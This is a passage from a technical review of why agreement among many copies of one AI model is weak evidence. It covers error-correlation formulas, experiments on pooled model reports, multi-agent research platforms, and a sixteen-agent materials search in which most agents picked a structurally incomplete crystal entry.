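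In their model the votes are independent once the evidence is fixed, but not once the truth is fixed. They illustrate the difference with an observer who knows that the defendant is guilty and learns that the first ten jurors have voted to acquit. The observer will conclude that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to acquit too. Under Condorcet's assumption, the ten votes would not help predict the eleventh.

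As with the jury of a million, a very large majority is right only as often as its evidence supports the correct answer. In earlier models, where jurors followed opinion leaders or schools of thought, a large jury could still become almost certain to be right as long as the votes were not too highly correlated.

Dietrich and List also work out how sure a court can be after the vote. If guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, and the evidence points the right way 90% of the time in either case, then even a unanimous vote by ten million jurors raises the probability of guilt only to 90%. A court that requires 95% could never convict anyone. In a jury that large, the size of the majority hardly matters, because a clear majority already shows which way the evidence points.

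Unlike copies of a model, their jurors each make separate mistakes in interpreting the evidence, and in a large jury those mistakes cancel. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent opinions?*, later distinguished four kinds of independence between opinions, and which of them holds depends on the causes people share. A shared base model is such a cause, so 32 agents that read the same document can also misread it in the same way.

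### What 32 readings of a memo are worth

Each of Bara's memos described a company's quarterly revenue in three segments and left out the total. It gave the first segment directly, the second as a percentage of the first, and the third as growth over the previous quarter. For example, the first might be 200, the second 60% of that, and the third 10% more than last quarter's 150, for a total of 485. The model had to calculate this total and report it as an estimate of the company's true revenue.

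A report could therefore be wrong for two reasons. Bara drew the true revenues from a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, and made the total in each memo differ from the true revenue by a random amount with a standard deviation of 50. The model also made mistakes reading the memo and doing the arithmetic. The variance of the memo's error is σ², and the variance of the reading error is ν².

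If the reading errors are independent of one another, the average of *m* reports on one memo has an error variance of σ² + ν²/*m*. More reports shrink the second term and leave the first untouched. Now take *k* reports that each come from a separate memo. All of their errors are independent, so their average has an error variance of (σ² + ν²)/*k*. Setting the two expressions equal gives

*k* = *m* / [1 + ρ(*m* − 1)], with ρ = σ² / (σ² + ν²).

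Here *k* is the effective number of reports, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of two reports on the same memo. If ρ is 0, every report counts in full, and if ρ is 1, all the reports together count as one. For values of ρ between 0 and 1, *k* rises with *m* but never exceeds 1/ρ.

Survey statisticians have used the formula for decades. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) found that when sources have correlated errors, the upper bounds on precision and value "tend to be remarkably low". A recent paper on AI trading signals, *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), applies the formula to calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, so the three models were equivalent to 1.03 independent voters.

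On 100 companies set aside for calibration, Bara estimated σ² at 2,519 and ν² at 5,108, so ρ is 0.33. By the formula, 32 reports on one memo are worth about 2.8 independent ones, and adding more reports can never raise that above about 3.

But the reading errors were not independent. All the reports came from one model, and if it took a percentage of the wrong figure once, it was likely to do so again. Bara estimated the correlation between the reading errors of two reports on the same memo, γ, at 0.719. The part of the error that all reports on a memo have in common is then σ² + γν² instead of σ², and the correlation between reports becomes

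ρ = (σ² + γν²) / (σ² + ν²) ≈ 0.81.

With this value, 32 reports count as about 1.2 independent reports, and adding more could not raise that above 1.23. Bara reports the variances and correlations but not these effective numbers, which, like the others in the table, are calculated from the reported figures.

| Reports on one memo | Worth, if reading errors are independent | Worth, with the measured correlation of 0.719 |
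|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.16 |
| 8 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| 16 | 2.7 | 1.21 |
| 32 | 2.8 | 1.22 |
| No limit | 3.0 | 1.23 |

The misleading memo accounts for 33% of the total error variance. Reading errors that the reports share because they came from the same model account for 48%, and reading errors unique to individual reports account for 19%. Averaging the reports reduces only the last part.

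A separate set of 300 companies provides a check on the table's last column. In that set, the error variance fell from 9,177 for a single report to 7,510 for the average of 32, a ratio of 1.22, which is in line with the table. If the reading errors had been independent, the variance should have fallen to about 2,700.

A model that reads well can still have a low effective number. A perfect reader would report the memo's total every time, so its 32 reports would count as exactly one, though that one would be more accurate than any Bara collected. Repeated readings of the same document should therefore become more redundant as models get better at reading.

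### What happens to a program that counts reports

In a study that used more than 20,000 model calls, Bara compared several programs for combining the reports into an estimate with a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. The simplest program treated all reports as independent. Its intervals contained the true revenue 94.0% of the time with one report per company, but only 26.3% of the time with 32 reports on the same memo.

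The estimates also became less accurate. As the number of reports rose from 1 to 32, the program's typical error grew from about 63 to 84, while the standard deviation it gave for its estimate fell from about 66 to 15. These figures are derived from Bara's scores. With one report, the program still gave weight to the general knowledge that revenues cluster around 500, which pulled extreme estimates toward that figure. With 32, it almost entirely ignored that knowledge and followed the reports.

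A second program accounted for the fact that the reports came from one memo but assumed that their reading errors were independent. Its intervals contained the truth between 85% and 94% of the time. A third program also accounted for the correlation of 0.719 between those errors, and its intervals contained the truth between 94.0% and 95.3% of the time. Bara decided to test the third program only after the second had fallen short, and therefore calls the result exploratory, although the correlation was estimated from the calibration companies, not the test companies.

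Bara then held the number of reports at 16 and varied the number of memos. When all 16 reports came from one memo, the simple program's intervals contained the truth 40% of the time, and the typical error was about 83 (again worked back from the scores). When each report had its own memo, the intervals contained the truth 92.7% of the time, the same as for the program that tracked the memos, and the typical error was 23.5. The simple program worked well once the reports were independent, as it assumed, so the shared memo had caused its poor results. Two reports from different memos would have been more informative than 32 reports from one.

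This result also depends on the task. Mistakes on one memo evidently did little to predict mistakes on the next, even though the same model read both, perhaps because each memo required a new calculation. A model with a fixed misconception about a disease or a material might apply it to every paper it reads, so separate papers would restore less of the lost evidence than separate memos did.

The figure of 1.2 comes from one small model, in the class of Anthropic's Haiku, and one kind of synthetic document, so it should not be applied to other systems. Bara also tried a larger model but could not use it because it offered no control over the randomness of its answers. The normal distribution fit the reading errors only roughly, since 1.2% of them were more than three standard deviations from the mean, instead of the expected 0.27%. The ceiling should still apply to other systems, because averaging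 does not remove errors that all the reports share.

### Different wording, same source

A system without records of where reports came from might compare their texts to find copies. Bara tested a program that groups reports with similar explanations and counts each group once. Each of 200 companies had four reports, based either on one memo or on four different memos, with explanations that used either similar or different vocabulary. Changing the vocabulary changed the number of groups by 1.4 on average. Going from one memo to four changed it by 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero.

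The test was rigged against the program, as Bara more or less acknowledges by calling it a deliberately artificial stress test. Separate software had replaced the model's explanations with stock phrases without looking at the originals, so the texts contained no trace of the memo for the program to find. The result shows that wording can be completely misleading, but not how often it is.

In a more natural test, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, edited 200 news articles the way newspapers edit agency stories, cutting the credit line and the ending. Software that looks for shared runs of words matched 92% of the edited copies to their originals. When three language models reworded the same articles, it matched none. A different method, which checks whether a report mentions any new people, places or organizations, separated the reworded copies almost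 perfectly from independent reports of the same event. But it recognized only 17% of the real articles that drew on a common source. Text can therefore give useful clues about copying, but a language model can easily remove the most obvious ones.

Even telling a model that reports are copies may not stop it from counting them as separate evidence. Metales and colleagues gave models false claims about invented people. Phi4, a small model from Microsoft, accepted 21% of the claims after one report and 90% after three identical reprints. When a note said the three were reprints of a single story, it still accepted 82%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, accepted 76% without the note and none with it.

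### Counting each source once

The obvious remedy, counting each root once however many reports it has, is right for exact copies but discards evidence when the reports are partly independent. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated the loss for yes-or-no questions. In their set-up, each of two sources may be right or wrong about the answer, and each issues three reports that can misstate its answer. Any single report is right 65% of the time.

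If the correlation between two reports from the same source is 0.3, three agreeing reports from it are worth 1.70 independent ones. Bara's formula, which assumes normally distributed errors, would give 1.88. The gap widens with more reports: with Shao and colleagues' parameters, even an unlimited number from such a source could be worth only about 1.77, while the formula allows up to 3.3. The formula therefore overstates the worth of agreeing reports on yes-or-no questions.

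Shao and colleagues told several models how reliable the reports were and how correlated they were with each other, then asked for the probability of the answer. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave three agreeing reports almost exactly the correct weight of 1.70. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them a weight of 2.64, and a weight of 2.9 when the three reports were certain to be identical. Telling the models to use only the first report from each source improved Haiku's answers when the reports were identical. But when errors in reports from the same source were independent, this instruction made Opus's and Sol's answers worse because they followed it and discarded good evidence.

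The two larger models could weigh the reports correctly because the prompt contained the correlation. Bara could measure it because the companies were invented and their true revenues were known. A team of agents investigating an open question doesn't know the true answer, so it has to estimate the correlation from other problems with known answers or from what it knows about how the reports were made.

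## Networks of agents that build on one another's results

ScienceClaw + Infinite, which Markus Buehler's group at MIT described in March 2026, is the network of AI agents that Wang and colleagues compare to crowd-sourced reasoning. ScienceClaw is the software the agents use, and Infinite is the website where they post findings and vote on them. The network records where each result came from, which makes it possible to check what an agreement is based on. In the group's example of convergence, a search for a better tumor-targeting peptide, the lines of evidence overlap more than the description suggests, and the peptide the agents proposed goes against some of that evidence.

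### How ScienceClaw + Infinite works

Each agent starts with a profile, a short file describing its research interests, preferred tools, and styles of curiosity and communication. The base model reads a version of this file before taking up any question. Wang and colleagues want a genomicist agent and a chemist agent to approach a topic differently, because agents that reasoned alike would only repeat one another. But in their main deployment, the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, two closely related models from Anthropic.

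Every six hours an agent reads recent posts on Infinite, looks for a gap in them and starts an investigation. It picks up to five tools from a catalog of more than 300, such as literature searches and sequence alignment, and runs them in order. Each tool run produces an artifact, a permanent record that contains the output and lists the artifact's parents, the earlier artifacts the tool used as input. A reader can follow the parents from a published number back to its evidence root.

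An agent that lacks some data can broadcast a request for it, called a need, and any agent with suitable tools can respond. The software ranks open needs by

priority = 2/(1 + *n*) + *c* + 0.5*d* + 0.2 log(1 + *t*),

where *n* is the number of answers so far, *c* counts similar requests, *d* is the number of steps between the requesting artifact and its earliest ancestor, and *t* is the age of the request in minutes. The first term falls from 2 to 1 as soon as one agent has answered. That saves work, but corroboration needs a second agent to answer the same question from other data, and the formula makes this less likely. An agent can get around it to some extent by asking for up to six variants of an answer.

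### Convergence as a merge

In ScienceClaw, "convergence" means that two or more agents have produced outputs that the same tool can use. The software merges the outputs, runs the tool on them and lists all the contributors' artifacts as parents of the result. An output qualifies if even one of its field names matches one of the tool's inputs, whether or not it agrees with the other outputs.

The results being merged may even contradict each other. Suppose two agents estimate how strongly a molecule binds, and one records 9 while the other later records 6 in a field of the same name. The software keeps the newest value, so the merged record contains 6 but lists both agents' artifacts as parents. It looks like a joint result, although the agents disagreed. The original artifacts still exist, but their contents stay in the agents' own storage, and Infinite receives only a summary of each.

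An optional program also searches the records for redundancy and conflict. If two artifacts with a common parent share more than 70% of their field names, the program merges them. A repeat of an analysis would normally have the same field names as the original, so the program can merge a replication with the result it was meant to check. Infinite lets agents label one post as replicating or contradicting another, and those labels would be a better place to look for corroboration than the merges.

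### Three lines of evidence for one binding motif

The peptide study comes closer to agreement in the ordinary sense. Drugs such as octreotide bind to SSTR2, a receptor that 80–90% of neuroendocrine tumors carry in unusually large numbers. Ten agents looked for a stronger binder, using 23 tools and producing 177 artifacts. They started from a peptide related to the hormone somatostatin, AGCKNFFWKTFTSC, where each letter stands for one amino acid.

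Some agents examined a measured structure of the receptor with a peptide attached and found that the contacts clustered around the amino acids K, T and C. Others lined up four related peptides and found that a stretch resembling CWKTCT varied least. Still others scored mutations with ESM-2, a language model that Meta trained to predict missing amino acids in natural protein sequences. Changes in that stretch generally scored low. Wang and colleagues describe this as agreement between "multiple independent sources of evidence".

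The structure has the best claim to independence because it comes from a physical measurement of the receptor. The alignment has a weaker claim because three of its four peptides are short analogs of the hormone, and chemists tend to design such analogs around the part they already believe does the binding. If they did so here, the letters WKT appear in all four partly because chemists put them there. ESM-2 overlaps with the alignment, since it was trained on sequences that evolution has preserved, probably including somatostatin from many animals. Its score also measures how natural a sequence looks, not how well it binds, and takes no account of the receptor.

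Schupbach's test makes the overlap easier to see. A rival explanation is that the motif is common only because evolution and drug designers have kept copying one hormone. The alignment and the ESM-2 scores would look much the same if that were true, so only the structure tests this explanation. The agents were also unlikely to be surprised by the result. Wang and colleagues note in their introduction that existing drugs bind through motifs derived from somatostatin, and the agents' base model was very likely trained on the same literature.

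### A candidate that the agreement does not support

The agents also proposed an optimized peptide, MGLKNFFLKTFTSC. It differs from the starting peptide in three places, although the study aimed to find single changes.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting peptide | A | G | C | K | N | F | F | W | K | T | F | T | S | C |
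| Candidate | **M** | G | **L** | K | N | F | F | **L** | K | T | F | T | S | C |

All four peptides in the alignment share the sequence WKT, which includes the W at position 8. The scan with the language model ESM-2 nevertheless favored replacing that W with L. The candidate has L there, following the language model rather than the alignment.

ESM-2 could plausibly score such a peptide higher for a reason that has nothing to do with SSTR2. Cells begin nearly every protein with M, L is the most common amino acid in proteins, and W and C are the two rarest, so all three changes make the peptide look more like proteins in general. If that is why the candidate scored well, ten more agents running ESM-2 would recommend the same changes for the same bad reason.

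Losing the C at position 3 may also make the candidate harder to close into a ring. Peptides often form a ring through a bond between two Cs, and the candidate has only one left. The agents found that the candidate was much heavier than octreotide, at about 1,639 daltons against 1,019, and suggested both shortening the peptide and closing it into a ring.

Wang and colleagues ran no docking calculations or molecular simulations to estimate binding, and they report no laboratory tests. They call the results "hypothesis-generating", which is fair. The agreement concerned a motif that was already known, and the evidence for the new peptide is mostly one model's score.

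### Borrowed ideas on EinsteinArena

Reading other agents' work can still make a search much more successful. One problem on EinsteinArena, the platform for open mathematical problems, is to find how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In three dimensions the answer is 12. In eleven dimensions the best known arrangement had 582 spheres for about forty years, and recent improvements had raised that to 593 before the platform opened in March 2026.

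Agents submitted arrangements of 594 spheres, and a program added up the overlaps between them. A total of zero would prove that 594 fit. An agent called Gradient reduced the total to 0.156, and for a long time several agents made only small improvements to that arrangement. Then alpha_omega_agents submitted a different one with a total of 0.0119. Other agents refined it until one of them, KawaiiCorgi, noticed that most of the numbers describing the angles between spheres were close to integers. It made them exact integers, and the total fell to zero. The platform's developers then had agents extend the method, first to 600 spheres and eventually to 604.

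At that stage, several agents had tried to fit 594 spheres, and all had got stuck with the total near 0.156. But they were refining the same arrangement, so their failures were weak evidence that 594 spheres would not fit in an arrangement none of them had tried.

The checking program was also a shared point of failure. According to *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild*, ordinary computer arithmetic could not always distinguish a valid arrangement from an invalid one, so the developers had to raise the program's precision to 80 digits. Until then, every agent could have been wrong in the same way.

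Park, Kontonis and colleagues measured how much agents gain from sharing their work in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026). They gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, which come without instructions. Newer models solve these games easily, so a difference is easier to see with a weaker one. Teams of five that shared notes and files solved the games 8.0% of the time on average, against 2.2% for the best of five separate agents. Matching the team took 33 separate agents. In one game, all 64 agents that worked alone failed, but teams of five succeeded 65% of the time.

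The advantage disappeared on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, where two communicating agents did no better than two working separately. On these tasks, agents may be unable to tell which of two partial solutions is better. Park and colleagues conclude that sharing helps when agents have enough computing time and a reliable score for choosing which results to adopt. When such a score is available, agreement between agents isn't needed as evidence.

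### Four agents and one training recipe

In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed a team of agents as it settled on a common approach. Four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 had 104 hours to train a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on six kinds of task. Each copy had eight GPUs, and none received research advice. The agents raised the model's score from 15.9 to 67.3, slightly above the 66.5 scored by a version its developer had trained.

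Within the first hour, all four agents chose the same public dataset, AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, as their main training material. It supplied 76–87% of the public data in each agent's first mixture. Over the campaign, they looked at only 43 of the 447 available datasets and used 27. None of them compared the main dataset with another while keeping other conditions equal.

Teamwork probably had little to do with this early agreement. The agents could read one another's files from the start, but none wrote a note for its teammates or used a teammate's model until hour 15.8, when the operator told them that the final result would count for the team. Zhou and colleagues' simpler explanation is that copies of one model start with the same expectations about what will work, in which case the four choices amounted to roughly one untested opinion.

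Once the agents began to share, they clearly benefited. One agent had found that its model repeated itself endlessly when it always chose the most likely next word, which is how it chose words in most of the tests. The agent fixed this by generating a quarter of the practice answers the same way, so that training penalized the repetition. This fix and a new set of practice problems raised the model's score from 49.7 to 57.3, and all four agents had adopted the fix within six hours of its first use. Among the models that led to the final submission, the best one trained by a single agent scored 61.7, and averaging models from different agents raised the score to 65.5.

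At hour 36 the same agent noticed how much the team depended on one dataset and trained a new model on other data. The new model scored about 55 when the team's best scored about 62, and mixing it into the main line lowered the logic score, so the agent dropped it. The comparison was hardly fair, because the main line had already been refined for a day and a half. By the fourth day all four agents were refining a single model and merging one another's versions of it.

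Any fault in the main dataset would have affected the whole team. A stronger model had written the dataset's worked solutions, and the agents rarely checked whether the answers in their data were correct. One agent thought some of the answers looked "like noise" and planned a filter, but never ran it. The four final models scored between 45.9 and 47.2 on a hidden test set. Zhou and colleagues warn against treating these results as independent repeats, and they had no comparison team that worked without sharing.

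They also cite an Anthropic study in which agents with the same model, software and context acted very much alike, and assigning them roles made little difference to their output. This is a reason to doubt that ScienceClaw's profiles add much independence.

### How quickly differences disappear

Teams could start with more variety if they used different base models, but they may lose it once the agents read one another's work. In *The Interaction Tax*, Ann, Liu and Tan (2026) tested teams of Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on optimization problems. After the agents read one another's complete solutions, the average distance between their solutions fell from 0.315 to 0.229, and most of the drop occurred in a single round. On a scale from 0 to 1, debate raised the scores of single-model teams by 0.012 and lowered those of mixed teams by 0.078, compared with working separately.

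The agents rarely combined ideas. On five of seven tasks, an agent assigned to merge several proposals copied the best one at least 80% of the time. Exchanging ideas did help when a mistake was easy to find and repair. On a packing problem with a weight limit, mixed-model teams produced valid answers in all ten debates, while single-model teams did so in two. These are small experiments on older models, usually with five runs per condition, so the size of the effects is uncertain.

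In *The Weight of Teamwork*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the same model throughout and varied which copies could read one another's work. On each of 100 problems, five copies of a small Qwen model each had ten attempts to find a formula that fit some data. The table gives the variety of formulas and how well they fit new data. A difference of −1 in fit would mean that the error was ten times as large.

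| Who reads whom | Different formulas per problem (median) | Fit, relative to separate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 8.5 | 0 |
| Everyone reads everyone | 7 | +0.10 (uncertain) |
| One central agent exchanges with the other four | 5 | +0.03 (uncertain) |
| Each reads one neighbor in a ring | 2 | −0.33 |

In the ring, one form of equation made up at least 80% of the team's proposals on 72 of the 100 problems. This never happened with separate agents. Anyone who judged the teams by their members' agreement would have trusted the ring most, but it gave the worst answers. The ring's shape may not be the cause, because its agents also took turns instead of working at the same time. Shi and colleagues found no consistent link between the number of formulas and the quality of the result.

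### Can scientists know too much about one another's results?

The ring's poor performance contrasts with a well-known result in the philosophy of science. Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, simulated scientists who exchange experimental results. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) explains this type of model. Each scientist chooses between two options, such as an old and a new treatment, and starts with a random degree of confidence in each. All of them use the option that looks better to them, see their own results and those of linked colleagues, and revise their confidence. The links can form a ring, a wheel with one scientist at the hub, or a complete network in which everyone sees everyone's results.

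Zollman found that a community is sometimes more reliable when its members know less about one another's results. In a complete network, an unlucky early result reaches everyone. For example, suppose the old treatment works half the time and the new one works either 60% or 40% of the time. The true rate is 60%, but the first laboratory to try the new treatment has only three successes in ten patients. (It would do that badly or worse about 5% of the time.) This result multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by (0.4/0.6)⁴, or about 0.2. A colleague who was 70% confident in the new treatment drops to about 32% and goes back to the old one, which provides no further information about the new one. If the whole community reacts this way, it never discovers the mistake. In a ring, only two neighbors see the bad result, so scientists elsewhere go on testing.

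The protection also slows the community down, since good results spread slowly too. Zollman found a robust trade-off between how reliably a community reaches the right conclusion and how quickly it does so. In *Social network structure and the achievement of consensus*, Zollman (2012) reported that more contact sometimes, but not always, helps a group reach both agreement and truth.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2015) showed that the benefit of fewer links depends on the model's parameters. It appears mainly when the problem is hard, with few scientists, small samples and nearly equal options. In the example above, a laboratory that tests the better treatment on ten patients sees more failures than successes about 17% of the time. With a hundred patients, this happens less than 2% of the time, so there are few misleading results to contain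 and little reason to give up the speed of a complete network.

AI agents also differ from Zollman's simulated scientists in their starting beliefs. The scientists begin with random beliefs, so some of them favor the new treatment, and sparse links give those few time to test it. The four Athanor agents all began with the same preference. Cutting the links between them would have preserved differences that arose later, but would not have made any of them choose a different dataset in the first hour.

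*Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?* (2026) compared several networks with the same agents and tasks. The agents' answers grew more alike in every network, though at different rates. Whether it helped for a few agents to dominate depended on how competent those agents were.

### Dividing the work

Park and colleagues cite the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1962 that scientists coordinate by adjusting their research to what others have achieved. These adjustments divide the labor without a planner, but they also spread scientists over different questions. Corroboration requires some of them to return to a question that already has an answer.

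In ScienceClaw's search for light, stiff and stable ceramics, eight agents did almost entirely different jobs. Some searched the literature, others took crystal structures and elastic data from the Materials Project database, and others calculated stiffness, checked stability or looked for ways to make the materials. They narrowed 212 ceramics down to 14 and then to seven, with boron carbide and boron suboxide as the best candidates. Because the agents did different parts of one chain of work, their number adds nothing to the case for boron carbide.

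*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes a system in which agents form teams around research directions and share a log of successes and failures. Three agents propose experiments and six run them, all on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gao and colleagues compared this system with agents that could not see one another's results, using the same amount of computing on four tasks. In predicting how cells communicate, the score was 0.924 with sharing and 0.435 without. The scores were much closer on a test of whether drugs block a heart channel, at 0.867 with sharing and 0.853 without.

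The log includes a list of dead ends, which keeps agents from repeating failed experiments. Agents retest small improvements with a different random seed before accepting them, which guards against false successes. If the list wrongly includes a good idea, that error could be harder to correct than a false success, because it would turn every team away from the idea, as the unlucky trial does in Zollman's complete network.

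Station, the system without a central planner, protects variety more directly. Its six agents run on models from three developers and publish papers for one another. An agent called the Supervisor makes each of the others commit to its own research direction for a fixed period and allows changes only in exceptional cases. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* tested the system on questions from three recent machine-learning papers. The agents were not shown the papers' findings and had no internet access. On average they rediscovered 62.7% of the findings, while other AI research systems rediscovered between 14% and 21%.

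On a question from a 2025 human-written paper, about whether a game-playing network forms plans, Station recovered 75.8% of the paper's findings. This agreement would mean little if the paper had been in the models' training data. But a rival system running on the same three models recovered at most 19.2%, so memory alone seems unlikely to explain Station's result.

Every 50 rounds, Station's agents stop to consider whether their research is worth continuing. GPT-5.5 writes all of these assessments, even for agents that run on Claude or Gemini, which reduces the variety Station gains from using different models. Station's developers wanted each agent to get an independent second opinion. But if GPT-5.5 wrongly finds a line of research uninteresting, GPT, Claude and Gemini agents may all abandon it.

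## Sixteen copies of one model search for a methane-storage material

The agents on Station and ScienceClaw can read one another's work. In *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery*, Jihan Kim (2026), a chemical engineer at KAIST in South Korea, instead kept sixteen agents apart. Kim gave each agent the same database of porous materials and asked which one would store methane best. All sixteen ran on Claude Opus 5 and had no information about the others. They searched in very different ways and together found the nine best valid materials Kim measured. But the top choice of fifteen agents was a database entry missing about half of the crystal it was supposed to describe.

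### The task

Metal-organic frameworks, or MOFs, are crystals in which carbon-based molecules, called linkers, connect metal atoms into a porous network. Methane sticks to the walls of the pores, so a tank filled with a suitable MOF can hold more gas than an empty tank at the same pressure. Performance is usually measured by deliverable capacity, the amount of methane in the full material minus the amount that remains when the tank counts as empty. A material that holds methane too tightly has a low deliverable capacity because much of the gas never comes out. Kim set the full and empty pressures at 65 and 5.8 bar, both at 25 °C. A capacity of 200 cm³/cm³ means that a liter of crystal delivers 200 liters of methane, measured at standard temperature and pressure. In decades of experiments and simulations, the best credible materials have reached about 190 to 200 cm³/cm³.

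The agents estimated capacity with a standard simulation. A program tries to insert, remove or move methane molecules at random in a model of the crystal, accepts or rejects each attempt according to the laws of thermodynamics, and averages the number of molecules inside. Kim fixed the software and its settings. The crystal was rigid, each methane molecule was a single uncharged ball, and the calculation ignored electric charges. That is reasonable for methane, but the simulation would run without an error message even if the crystal had an impossible electric charge.

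The crystals came from CoRE MOF 2024, a collection of structures from published experiments that Zhao, Brabson and colleagues prepared for simulation (*CoRE MOF DB*, 2025). Each agent received the same 12,499 entries and had up to a week, $280 for model use and 1,610 hours of processor time. Simulating every entry would have taken about fourteen times as much processor time, so the agents had to choose which entries to simulate. At the end, each had to name the best material it could validate and estimate the highest capacity the database could offer.

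Kim also prepared an answer key that the agents never saw. Part of it was an audit, completed before launch, that added up the electric charges in every entry. A real crystal is neutral overall, and the audit correctly returned zero for 70 test structures. It flagged 406 entries whose charges did not balance. Most were too dense to store much methane, but six had unusually large empty spaces that could produce a falsely high capacity. Kim excluded those six from the valid answers but left them in the agents' database.

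For the other part, a reference calculation, Kim simulated 2,344 of the entries that had passed the audit. Of these, 1,497 were a random sample, to show what was typical. Their median capacity was 46, and only 6% exceeded 150. Kim used a rule based on pore size to pick the other 847 from where the best materials were most likely to be. Kim settled this selection before reading any of the agents' reports.

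### Different routes to the same materials

Every agent began by submitting a simulation job, but no two made the same first five moves. Kim later sorted their searches into four strategies. Some agents calculated simple properties, such as pore size, for all the crystals, then trained a small statistical model on a sample and simulated the crystals it ranked highest. Others ran fast, rough simulations on as many entries as possible. A third group worked through the entries one after another on one or two processor cores. A fourth group used the entries to design new structures. The agents reported screening between 106 and 5,006 structures each.

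The agents had permission to modify structures but no instruction to do so. Eight of them did, and built 2,253 hypothetical crystals. One agent removed one of the two interlocking networks in a crystal, and the simulated capacity rose from 75 to 204. Another added methyl groups to its leading materials and found that all 20 variants were worse than the originals. Nobody has checked whether the modified crystals could exist.

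Apart from the faulty entry, the agents largely agreed on the best materials in the database. Eleven of them reported the same copper framework, and ten separate high-accuracy simulations put its capacity between 198.9 and 200.1. Kim's reference calculation gave 199.4, the highest value among the 2,344 structures. Frameworks based on vanadium, ytterbium and indium came next, at 195 to 198. Together, the agents named the nine highest-scoring structures in the reference set but missed the tenth, which scored 190.2.

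Most of this success came from pooling the reports. On average, the agents that began with simple properties named 2.4 of the top ten, those that screened broadly named 2.0, and those that worked through candidates one by one named 1.5. Searching more did not seem to help either. One agent that left only 30 simulation outputs on disk named three of the top ten, while the agent that left the most, covering 12,465 structures, named none.

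The reference calculation largely rules out the possibility that the agents, all copies of one model, missed something better by searching the same part of the database. They did all end up among the crystals with the most empty space, but a random sample of about 16% of the remaining entries found nothing better. Kim allows that a few good ones may still be missing. Kim also used the same database and simulation settings as the agents, so the calculation confirms which entries score highest but not how much methane a real material would deliver.

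### A crystal without its ions

Fifteen of the sixteen agents ranked a different copper framework above all of these, reporting capacities between 206.7 and 207.2 with a standard deviation of 0.12. Judged by agreement alone, this was the best-supported finding of the experiment. Eleven agents backed the valid copper framework, and their values were more spread out.

The entry comes from a material called BSF-71, in which copper ions and linkers form flat square grids stacked in layers. Each copper ion has a charge of +2 and the linkers are neutral, so negative ions between the layers balance the charge. Each of these is a cage of twelve boron and twelve chlorine atoms with a charge of −2. The database entry leaves out these ions, along with the acetone solvent in the published crystal structure. Removing the solvent was right, since users dry a MOF before filling it with gas, but the ions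 are part of the material. Without them, the space they occupied looks like empty pores that could hold methane.

Much of the crystal was missing. The Crystallography Open Database's *Information card for entry 7241528* (2020) gives the formula of a crystal from the original paper that matches BSF-71. The formula corresponds to one copper ion, two linkers, one boron-chlorine ion and four acetone molecules. Without the acetone, the boron-chlorine ions make up 51% of the crystal's weight.

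The likely cause is how software prepares crystal structures for simulation. The program that Zhao and colleagues used works out which atoms are bonded from the distances between them. It then keeps the largest connected network and deletes loose pieces as solvent, unless their composition appears on a list of known ions. According to *Supramolecular Cu(ii)–dipyridyl frameworks featuring weakly coordinating dodecaborate dianions for selective gas separation* (2021), which first described BSF-71, the boron-chlorine ions bind so weakly that solvent molecules bind to the copper instead. The ions therefore count as loose pieces, and ions this unusual might not be on the list. Chung and Lah (2026), in *Hunting Structural Demons in Digital Reticular Chemistry*, describe a zinc framework that lost its positive ions in a similar way. Zhao and colleagues ran two automatic tests for faulty structures,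 but they acknowledge that the tests are imperfect.

Six of the 12,499 entries, or about one in 2,000, combined unbalanced charges with suspiciously large spaces, and one of the six ranked first. That proportion understates the chance that an agent would choose such an entry, because the agents were looking for the highest capacity rather than picking at random. False pore space raises the calculated capacity, so a careful search moves these entries toward the top of the list.

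### Warning signs

At least ten agents noted oddities in their top material, including copper atoms with nothing attached where a bond should be, a very low density, a lot of empty space, and unconnected flat sheets. Some found that their statistical models had predicted a far lower capacity than the simulation gave. The agents took each oddity as a reason for the material's high performance, and none asked whether the file was complete. The capacity was another sign of a problem, since it was about 7 above the top of the credible range.

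One agent almost found the mistake. It wrote its own test of the crystal's chemistry and correctly calculated a total charge of +8 on the four copper ions in the repeating unit. It then balanced that charge with negative groups that were not in the file, apparently because it knew that such a material ought to have some. None of the agents tested its own tools on structures with a known answer, as Kim had done with the audit before trusting it.

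The sixteenth agent avoided the mistake by luck, because it never examined the entry. All fifteen agents that did examine it chose it. If each had had an 18% chance of recognizing the defect, all fifteen would have missed it only one time in twenty, so this model's chance of recognizing it was probably lower. Repeated runs of one model are a good way to measure how consistently it behaves, including how consistently it makes a particular mistake.

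### Why enforced checks did not help

Kim also tested whether stricter rules would lead to better conclusions. Eight randomly chosen agents had to pass seven checks, including random audits and a rerun of the simulation of their best material. The other eight received the same scientific advice without enforcement. The table gives the number of agents in each group.

| | With enforced checks (8 agents) | Without (8 agents) |
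|---|---|---|
| Reran the final calculation from its own saved files | 8 | 1 |
| Tried to disprove its own claim | 2 | 3 |
| Chose the incomplete entry | 7 | 8 |
| Recognized that the entry was incomplete | 0 | 0 |

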